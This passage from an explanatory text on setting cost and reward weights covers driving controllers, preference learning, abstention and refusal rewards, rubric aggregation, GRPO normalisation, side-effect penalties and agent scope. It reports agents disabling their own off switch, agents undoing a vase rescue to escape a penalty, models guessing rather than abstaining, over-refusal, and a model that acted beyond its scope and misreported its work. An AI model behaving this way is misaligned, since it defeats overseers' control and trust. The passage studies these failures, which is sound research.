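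The ban on offsetting counts against swerving into the cyclist, even to save several pedestrians. The commission left open cases where several people are already in immediate danger. Choosing the course in which the fewest people die seemed reasonable, but the members could not fully agree.

### Small risks on every trip

*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) argues that attention to trolley dilemmas distracts from design choices that matter far more morally. Roff is probably right about emergencies in which a car must choose a victim, because they are rare and the car would seldom have enough information to compare the outcomes.

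The objection is much weaker against the weights themselves, because they also affect ordinary driving. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) points out that ethical models have often concentrated on rare dilemmas and neglected routine decisions such as overtaking cyclists. Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists 50 million times a year, and a slightly higher weight on progress raises the chance of a serious injury by 1 in 10 million each time. About five more cyclists would be seriously injured each year, even though no car faced a dilemma.

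## Inferring weights from human behaviour and choices

Few people could say how much time a trip must save to justify a 1 in 10 million chance of seriously injuring a cyclist, yet drivers make a trade like this every time they overtake one. Researchers therefore try to infer the weights from what people do or from how they choose between examples.

### Working back from a controller to its costs

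In feedback control, inferring weights from behaviour is called the *inverse optimal control* problem, which Kalman posed in 1964. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) splits it into determining whether a given stabilising controller is optimal for some quadratic cost and, if so, finding all such costs.

For the lane-keeping car, the best gain is √(q/r), where q is the weight on the squared offset and r the weight on the squared sideways speed. An observer who sees the car correct its offset with a gain of 2 per second can conclude that q/r = 4. The weights could be 4 and 1 or 400 and 100, and further observation can't show which, because both pairs produce the same steering from every position.

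The inferred ratio also depends on the observer's model of the road. On the cambered road, where an uncorrected offset y grows at 0.75y per second, a gain of k is optimal when q/r = k(k − 1.5). A gain of 2 now implies equal weights, so an observer who overlooks the camber would overestimate the offset weight by a factor of four. A gain of 1 implies a ratio of −0.5, so no cost with non-negative weights makes that steering optimal, even though the car would still drift back to the lane centre.

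When a system has several state variables, its behaviour can leave more than the overall scale of the weights undetermined. Suppose the car's input is its sideways acceleration, and the cost includes a term c × offset × sideways speed. Over a manoeuvre that ends at the lane centre, this term adds up to −c/2 times the square of the starting offset. The steering cannot change that total, so an observer cannot infer c from it. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, prove that identifying the cost of a related regulator is ill-posed in general. Their estimator still converges to the true gain as data accumulates, so an observer can learn to predict the controller's actions without learning its costs.

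### Matching what drivers do on average

People are less consistent than a regulator. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations, but the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that here too, many reward functions can have the same optimal policy. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by choosing the probabilities that match the drivers' average behaviour and otherwise favour no path over another. With costs in place of rewards, the method works like this:

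1. Describe each path by its features f, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns.
2. Average each feature over the demonstrated paths.
3. Give every possible path a probability proportional to e^(−θ·f), where θ holds the cost weights. Paths with equal costs are then equally likely, and the probability falls exponentially as the cost rises.
4. Calculate the average features these probabilities predict, and update the weights: θ ← θ + η × (predicted average − demonstrated average).
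5. Repeat until the averages match.

Suppose a driver comes up behind a cyclist and can either pass closely at once or wait ten seconds for a gap. The driver passes closely 20% of the time. Fix the cost of the wait at 1, start the cost of a close pass at 0, and use a step size η of 2:

| Round | Cost of a close pass | Predicted close passes | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | +1.06 |
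| 2 | 1.06 | 48% | +0.57 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 35% | +0.29 |
| 4 | 1.93 | 28% | +0.17 |
| Limit | 2.39 | 20% | 0 |

A close pass therefore seems more than twice as bad as the wait, but this depends on the assumed cost of waiting. The driver's 20% determines only the difference between the two costs, about 1.39. If the wait cost 5, a close pass would cost 6.39 and be only 28% worse. In this model, larger weights describe a more consistent driver, so a single situation can't separate strong preferences from consistent choices, but waits of different lengths can. If the same driver passes closely half the time when the wait is twenty seconds, a close pass costs as much as a twenty-second wait.

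Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes by 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns, then tested the model on 7,403 trips held out from training. The model's most likely route between the start and destination shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. They reported the learned costs in seconds, converting them by fixing the speed on interstates at 65 mph.

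Demonstrations are far less informative about disasters. If no demonstrated trip includes a collision, the demonstrated average number of collisions is zero and the predicted average is always slightly higher, so the update keeps raising the collision weight. A penalty on large weights will stop the increase, but the final weight then depends on that penalty and hardly at all on the drivers.

Examples of doing nothing can be missing from the data in the same way. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) fitted a planner's weights to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people. Each pair drove two small electric vehicles side by side along office corridors while talking. The vehicles were almost always at cruising speed, but the planner also has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. Without low-speed examples,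 the fit would not have determined a penalty for standing still, so the researchers took a quarter of their 900 samples from moments when the speed was below 0.6 m/s. They also included a reward for progress to keep the vehicles moving.

Morales and Ferreri later changed several of the fitted weights. In simulated corridors without obstacles, the planner kept the vehicles in a formation suited to conversation 81% to 92% of the time, depending on direction. The human drivers had done so 53% to 56% of the time. We can't tell from their driving alone whether they wanted to stay in formation but couldn't, or cared about it less than the planner's cost function implies.

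### Asking people to compare trips

People may also want a car to drive differently from how they drive. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which people thought they wanted an automated car to drive like them but preferred a more defensive one. Weights inferred from their own driving would have made the car too aggressive for them.

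Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, instead show people two simulated trajectories and ask which they prefer. This also helps with manoeuvres that are hard to demonstrate, and nobody has to give a trip a numerical score. Developers of language models use comparisons between answers in much the same way.

The usual model of a choice between trips A and B is logistic:

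P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The reward R is the weighted sum of a trip's features. The person chooses trip A half the time if the two trips have equal rewards, and 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1.

Suppose a designer wants to know how many unnecessary firm stops are as bad as one close pass of a cyclist. A stop costs 1, and the designer considers 1, 3 and 9 equally likely as the cost of a close pass. The first question offers a trip with one close pass or a trip with two firm stops, and the passenger chooses the stops. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of that answer, then rescaling so that they sum to 1, gives:

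| Cost of a close pass | Before | Probability of choosing the stops | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.27 | 13% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.73 | 37% |
| 9 | 33% | 0.999 | 50% |

Repeating the question would teach the designer little, because the passenger would probably give the same answer. Sadigh and colleagues choose each question to remove as much as possible from the remaining distribution of weights, whichever answer comes back. With two possible answers, that means the question whose outcome is hardest to predict:

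| Firm stops offered against one close pass | Predicted chance of choosing the stops |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 6 | 49% |
| 20 | Almost 0% |

The best question here offers the passenger six stops. If the passenger still chooses the stops, the probability that the weight on a close pass is 9 rises from 50% to 96%.

This rule can select a choice between two identical trips, because the answer is perfectly unpredictable even though it reveals nothing. A later rule selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which excludes identical trips. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, report that this later rule performs better but can produce bizarre questions, such as a choice between a car that repeatedly crashes into another vehicle and a car that leaves the road and drives backwards. They therefore show only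 trips that are optimal for some plausible set of weights.

### How many questions it takes

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) asked ten people 150 questions each about a simulated car. The reward function had four features: staying in lane, speed, heading and distance from another vehicle. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible steering in a scenario where the speed was fixed.

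Computing the best question took 79 seconds, too long to keep a person waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore generated questions in batches of ten, which cut the time to about 5.5 seconds per question. But their method can't use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose later ones, so it usually needs more questions to learn the same weights.

Seventy questions is a lot for four weights. So many are needed mainly because each answer carries at most one bit of information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) therefore combine comparisons with demonstrations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Basu and colleagues also ask which feature mattered most in each choice. In their laboratory study of driving style, people preferred the car trained with the extra question to one trained on comparisons alone.

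More recent work uses far fewer questions. Participants in the user study for *CRED* (2026) answered six per task. The researchers had told them what to value, for example that a metre on asphalt was 50 times as bad as a metre on a paved path, not counting a separate penalty for distance. This let the researchers check the inferred weights against the correct ones. The study doesn't show whether six answers would capture people's own preferences.

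### When people's answers mislead

The logistic model assumes that people make mistakes mainly when two options are nearly equal. Real people also misread a scene or press the wrong button, and these errors can badly distort the inferred cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a passenger would never accept a collision to save five minutes but presses the wrong button once in 20 times. Fitting the model to these choices gives the collision a cost only 2.9 higher than that of the delay, however severe the collision is. If five minutes of delay costs 1, the collision costs 3.9, about as much as 20 minutes of delay.

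A designer can allow for mistaken answers by adding a fixed rate of random answers to the model. But a mistake looks the same in the data as an unusual preference that someone really holds. One of Bıyık and Sadigh's ten participants preferred colliding to leaving the road. Another mistook some of the simulated collisions for near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. A car that used weights learned from their answers would treat real collisions based on how they had interpreted a simple animation.

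The error rate also varies with the type of question. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated how consistently people's choices followed their own weights. On a scale where 0 is random, consistency averaged 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with the added question, which correspond to 83% and 99.6% correct choices at a reward difference of 1. The added question may have helped people think, or the comparisons may have been easier because the two trips differed in fewer ways. A designer who assumed the same error rate for both types would overweight the features that the easier questions covered.

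No number of answers can reveal the weight of a feature the designer left out. Katz and colleagues asked 15 drivers 100 questions each, then added one feature that a neural network learned from the answers. This improved predictions of 75 further choices for 14 of the drivers, by 2% to 21%. But nobody chose or named the extra feature, so the designer has to work out what it rewards.

### Learning a passenger's preferences without learning the price of a crash

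One response to the collision problem is to fix the weight on collision risk and learn only the other weights. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, inferring a passenger's weights on speed, smoothness and motion sickness from pairs of trips. These three weights always add up to 1, so a passenger in a hurry can give up comfort for speed but can't raise their total weight relative to collision risk. A separate supervisor checks each plan 1.5 seconds ahead and overrides it if it predicts that the car will collide or leave the road.

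In simulation, learning improved the passenger's average emotion score in seven of nine scenarios, and the car had no collisions. The supervisor intervened 1.6% of the time during the learning runs, which suggests that the cost function alone would not have been safe enough. Three formulas stood in for human passengers. One of them outputs extreme unhappiness as soon as sickness passes a threshold, which is hard to represent with a weighted sum of smooth costs.

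Other systems adapt the policy directly, without inferring weights. *Drive My Way* (2026) adjusts a driving model to the habits of individual drivers. *ChairNav* (2026) learns how a wheelchair user likes to travel from the times the user takes over the controls. Adding synthesised preference labels to that data reduced the average error in predicting the user's path from 0.208 to 0.161 metres. After training on the user's preferences, the average error on general driving rose from 0.213 to 0.237 metres. Such a policy may suit its user well, but a designer can't read from it how much delay it trades for lower risk.

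### Treating a stated reward as evidence

When several reward functions explain the same behaviour, the choice between them makes no difference until the controller meets something new. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to reward functions that a designer has written down. Their controller treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and assumes that

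P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In one example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, then sends it somewhere that also has lava. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that optimises the function as written drives straight through the lava.

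On Alice's training maps, the lava weight always multiplies zero, so every value of it produces the same behaviour. Her reward function is therefore no evidence for any particular value. The robot learns how she trades grass against distance but remains uncertain about lava.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, the detour takes 8 steps, and each step costs 1. The robot considers three possible costs for lava equally likely:

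| Cost of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (a benefit) | −6 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 8 |
| Worst case | 14 | 8 |

A robot that minimises the average cost still crosses the lava, because planning with the average is the same as planning with a lava cost of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, which makes it take the detour.

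In the simulations, this robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it received only raw measurements of the ground, with no category for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. A planner can't be cautious about something the perception software has reported as familiar, as with the pedestrian in Tempe.

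Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the candidate rewards have no common zero. One option is an *inaction baseline*, which measures every plan against staying put. Staying put then scores 0 under every candidate, and the robot moves only if some plan scores above 0 under all of them. This is a safe default for a robot on a lawn, but a car that stops on a motorway at the first patch of unfamiliar road surface could cause a rear-end collision. In tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, average behaviour in training was a better reference point than the starting position, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

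The same caution has a drawback even for the robot. If the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold instead of lava, the table would be identical and the robot would still go around it. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one, and it assumes that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern, whereas real designers may repeatedly forget the same kind of thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to improving the method, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that approach. The robot could learn whether to cross by asking a single question about the strange terrain, provided it can wait safely for the answer.

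## Rewards for AI agents that can act, ask or abstain

A robot on unfamiliar ground can sometimes wait and ask, and a language model can abstain from answering a hard question. How often the model should abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Answering or abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose giving the model a confidence threshold t with each question. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is

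p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so one error cancels three correct answers. (The preprint prints this penalty as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) Grading by accuracy alone is the case t = 0, where errors cost nothing:

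| Response | Expected score at t = 0.75 | Expected score under accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with confidence 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer with confidence 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

When a benchmark scores only accuracy, guessing somebody's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers optimise models to do well on such tests, so the models learn to guess. The birthday calculation proves that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the models' guessing results from that incentive.

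*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule as a training reward but multiplies every score by 1 − t, so a correct answer earns 1 − t and an error loses t. This doesn't change the best choice on any single question, but it matters when training mixes thresholds. Without it, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2 points at t = 0.5 and 10 points at t = 0.9, so questions with strict thresholds would dominate training. Rescaling makes the gap 1 point at every threshold.

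The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident but right 60% of the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose 0.6 points per question on average. The model's decisions also have to change with the threshold. If it declines the same questions at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, it is abstaining without following the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests this distinction in open models. It also collects each model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, which can be compared with its decision.

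Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because no single model can be best under every unstated penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) omits the threshold to measure how often commercial question-answering products abstain as shipped. It deducts 4 points per error, so answering and abstaining have the same expected score when the chance of error is 20% (the *indifference point*).

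Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user. A high penalty can also stall training, as it did for the car that learned to stay parked. A model that answers every question and is right 40% of the time averages −1.4 at t = 0.75, so it scores better by never answering until it learns which of its answers are likely to be right.

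### Refusing a request

Refusing is another way for a model to do nothing, and it does harm if the user had a legitimate purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used to train its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. One such model, o3, gave a full technical answer to a question about setting off fireworks material from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

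According to a summary by Yuan and colleagues, the 2023 method Safe RLHF treats harm as a cost and constrains it with a Lagrange multiplier, the self-adjusting weight described earlier. If the constraint applies to average harm, the model can offset a harmful answer to one user by being cautious with others.

OpenAI's newer method, *safe-completion training*, scores each response by a product:

reward = h × s

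Here h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets s = 0, and milder ones get values in between. A response can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or, if that would break the policy, by explaining the refusal and offering safe alternatives. With invented scores for a request that could serve good or bad purposes:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
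|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| General explanation without operational detail | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The credit for alternatives matters because the score is a product, so a useless response gets zero. Without that credit, a refusal could score as badly as a severe violation, just as the parked car scored the same as the crashed one.

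Multiplying safety by helpfulness still trades one against the other when a violation is mild. If the full answer had a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0.7, its reward would be 0.7, higher than that of the general explanation. In this example, the full answer gets the higher reward whenever its safety score exceeds the helpfulness score of the best compliant response. Making the compliant response more helpful therefore reduces the incentive to break the policy without changing how the reward treats harm.

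Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions. They graded responses to about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts. In the first comparison, safe completions made responses to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same for clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, apart from a slight decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

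Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses could have done moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

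The evidence on over-refusal is less direct because the main results report a helpfulness score from 1 to 4, in which a bare refusal gets 1, rather than the rate of wrongly refused requests. In the controlled pair, this score rose slightly for benign and ambiguous requests and by more than a full point for malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious requests comes from better refusals, since the scale, like the training reward, gives credit for safety advice and alternatives. The small gain on benign requests is therefore the better measure of how much over-refusal fell.

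Other work, such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal boundary and changes only what the model says when it refuses. OpenAI still evaluates safe completions, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on them, including a part on agents.

### Adding up a checklist

For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria that a second language model applies to each response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual way of combining the results. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ and gets a mark mᵢ of 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise:

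reward = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a version that adds negative weights for behaviour to avoid and counts only the positive weights in the denominator. It points out that a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easy ones. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack. Telling them to call an ambulance has a weight of 5, and four points of style have a weight of 2 each. A response that meets all four points of style but doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance scores 8/13, or 0.62. One that tells them to call an ambulance but meets only one point of style scores 7/13, or 0.54.

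*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this by setting the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for agents, gives a penalty score to any dimension in which the agent breaks a strict rule. Its weights also depend on the type of task, so the designer can penalize idleness more on harmless tasks and reward caution more on risky ones. *SafeAgent* (2025) notes that an agent that ends every task immediately would score 100% on safety, just as the parked car earned full marks for caution alone.

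A designer who doesn't want to choose weights can give the whole checklist to the judging model and ask for one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* calls this implicit aggregation. The judging model then sets the trade-offs between checklist items, and the designer can't inspect them.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that judges separate good from bad responses more sharply on some criteria than on others. If a judge gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.2 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, then before weighting, meeting the first adds 0.7 and meeting the second adds only 0.2.

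### How normalisation changes the weights

Many developers train on these rewards with *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each one:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and then normalise the total.

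*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that summing rewards before normalizing them can hide how many objectives a response satisfies. Its example has two responses, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better response now satisfies both objectives instead of one.

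Dividing by each group's standard deviation is a serious problem for a designer who uses large weights to mark disasters. Suppose an agent's two attempts at one task differ only in length, which is worth 1 point. On another task, one of the two attempts deletes the user's files, which carries a penalty of 1,000 points. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 for both tasks, so deleting files has no more influence on training than being long-winded. The 1,000-to-1 ratio has an effect only when both differences occur in the same group. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies GRPO to planning vehicle paths, describes the division as a hidden weight on each group and warns that it can distort the priorities a designer expressed through reward sizes.

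Within a group, dividing the total by one number leaves the ratios between weights unchanged, but a reward on a large scale can swamp the others. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward's variance accounts for 91.1% of the total that sets the scale for all of them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) therefore normalises each reward separately before adding them, as does GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, with up to 10 points for progress and 1 for staying safe:

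| Attempt | Progress | Safety | Plain sum | Sum after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.60 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.47 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2.07 |

The plain sum favours the unsafe attempt A. Separate normalisation favours B because it makes safety count for 3.7 times as much relative to progress, even though the designer's weights are equal in both columns.

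That factor depends on the attempts in the group, so the designer doesn't control it. When half of the attempts are unsafe, a violation lowers the normalised safety score by 2. When one in sixteen is unsafe, it lowers the score by 4.1. When all of them are unsafe, safety has no effect because there is no safe attempt to compare with. Separate normalisation also doesn't guarantee safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which normalises five rewards this way for comparison, warns that a run with a goal reward of 8 and a safety violation could still outrank a safe run with a goal reward of 5.

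Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a reward's weight changes behaviour. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly in under 4,000 tokens (word fragments), with one reward for being correct and one for being short. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected how often the model exceeded the limit, and only cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference. Being short is much easier to learn than being correct, so the model learned it first even at 0.5.

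They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. On problems from a difficult competition, AIME, the results were:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

After this change, the model also responded more predictably to the weight on length. Refusing and stopping are easy to learn too, so an agent rewarded only for caution may learn to stop long before it learns to do the task safely. Making part of that reward conditional on useful work might help, as long as the agent still gets some reward for stopping when it can't continue safely.

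### Penalising side effects

All these rewards depend on someone having thought of the harm in advance. A *side-effect penalty* tries to cover the rest by charging the agent for changing its surroundings, whatever the change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward as

task reward − β × d(s; b)

Here s is the current state, b is a *baseline* state, d measures how much the two differ, and β is the weight. With the right β, a robot won't break a vase to save a few steps but can still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

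*Relative reachability* measures the difference by the options the agent has destroyed:

d(s; b) = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x with certainty, and lower if it might fail. A discounted version is also lower for states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, giving eight possible states. With all three intact, the agent can reach all eight. After breaking one vase, it can no longer reach four of them, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After breaking all three, it can no longer reach seven, so the penalty is 7/8. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 after the first vase is broken, so breaking the other two adds no further penalty.

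*Attainable utility preservation* uses a set of auxiliary reward functions and measures how far the agent's ability to earn each of them has changed:

d(s; b) = average over auxiliary rewards r of |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|

V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could get from state s if r were its only goal. With three vases and one auxiliary reward for keeping each intact, breaking one vase gives a penalty of 1/3 and breaking all three gives a penalty of 1. The designer doesn't have to choose the auxiliary rewards carefully. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated ones produced cautious but effective behaviour in small simulated worlds.

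This formula uses the absolute difference, so it penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. In one test, agents disabled their own off switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it also covered gains. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also stop an agent from making useful changes.

### What counts as doing nothing

The choice of baseline determines which changes the agent pays for, and Krakovna and colleagues compare three.

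The obvious baseline for penalizing an agent's side effects is the starting state, but this also penalizes the agent for changes that other people make. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, and the agent only has to walk past. With this baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. An agent with no penalty usually leaves the sushi alone.

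The inaction baseline mentioned earlier avoids this because it compares the result with doing nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent receives no penalty. But suppose the agent's task is to take a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect for the rest of the run. If the penalty is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can collect its reward for the rescue, put the vase back on the belt and avoid most of the 15-point penalty. Agents did this in the experiments.

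The *stepwise* inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on the belt, the method must also simulate how the actual and baseline states would develop if the agent then did nothing.

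| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box the agent must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction from the start | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Inaction from the last step | Passes | Passes | Passes |

These results are for relative reachability with discounting. In the box test, the agent has to push the box aside without trapping it in a corner.

The stepwise baseline can fail too, as Krakovna and colleagues show with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but then the designer has to define inaction separately for each task. The stepwise baseline also gives an agent no reason to correct its mistakes. If it accidentally puts a vase on the belt, it is penalized once, and from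 then on the baseline includes the broken vase.

Both inaction baselines also fail to penalize harm the agent allows by doing nothing. The agent rescues the vase only because the designers gave it 50 points for doing so. Without that reward, it would lose nothing by letting the vase fall, and under the absolute measure it would be penalized for saving it. The equivalent in collision avoidance would be a cost function that penalizes induced conflicts but not unresolved ones, and a system using it would never alert. A side-effect penalty can therefore cover only harm the agent causes by acting. The designer still has to anticipate preventable harm and cover it in the task reward.

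Krakovna and colleagues also had two advantages in their favourable results that real systems lack. They used a perfect simulator to work out what inaction would lead to, and for each world they chose the β that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see.

### Side-effect penalties in current agents

It is unclear whether any large developer trains its agents with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation. For language-model agents, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds that researchers have mostly used evaluations to deal with side effects. Others use guards outside the model, such as software that blocks hard-to-reverse actions.

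*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a related penalty on language-model agents that work for different teams and ask each other for favours, some of which can harm an absent team. Penalising that harm cut its frequency in those risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so the agents became safer partly by helping less. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions let agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways.

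*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by allowing other scoring functions and adjusting the penalty's weight while the system runs. The method is meant to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer sets an acceptable rate for these outcomes instead of setting β, but someone still has to recognise them when they happen.

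### Staying within scope

An agent's scope is what its user has authorised it to do. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

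Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. These reports give no failure rates, so the size of either change is unknown.

A model's results can depend heavily on the test, as they did for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation.

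The reports do not say how OpenAI's training rewards stopping or asking, but a simple model shows why the balance is hard to find. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle that it could get past only by exceeding its scope. Finishing the task earns 1, and the unauthorised route works 90% of the time. If the agent asks, the user approves that route half the time, and the interruption costs 0.1. Exceeding the scope without permission costs 3 if the grader notices:

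| Choice | Reward for finishing only | Grader notices every violation | Grader notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
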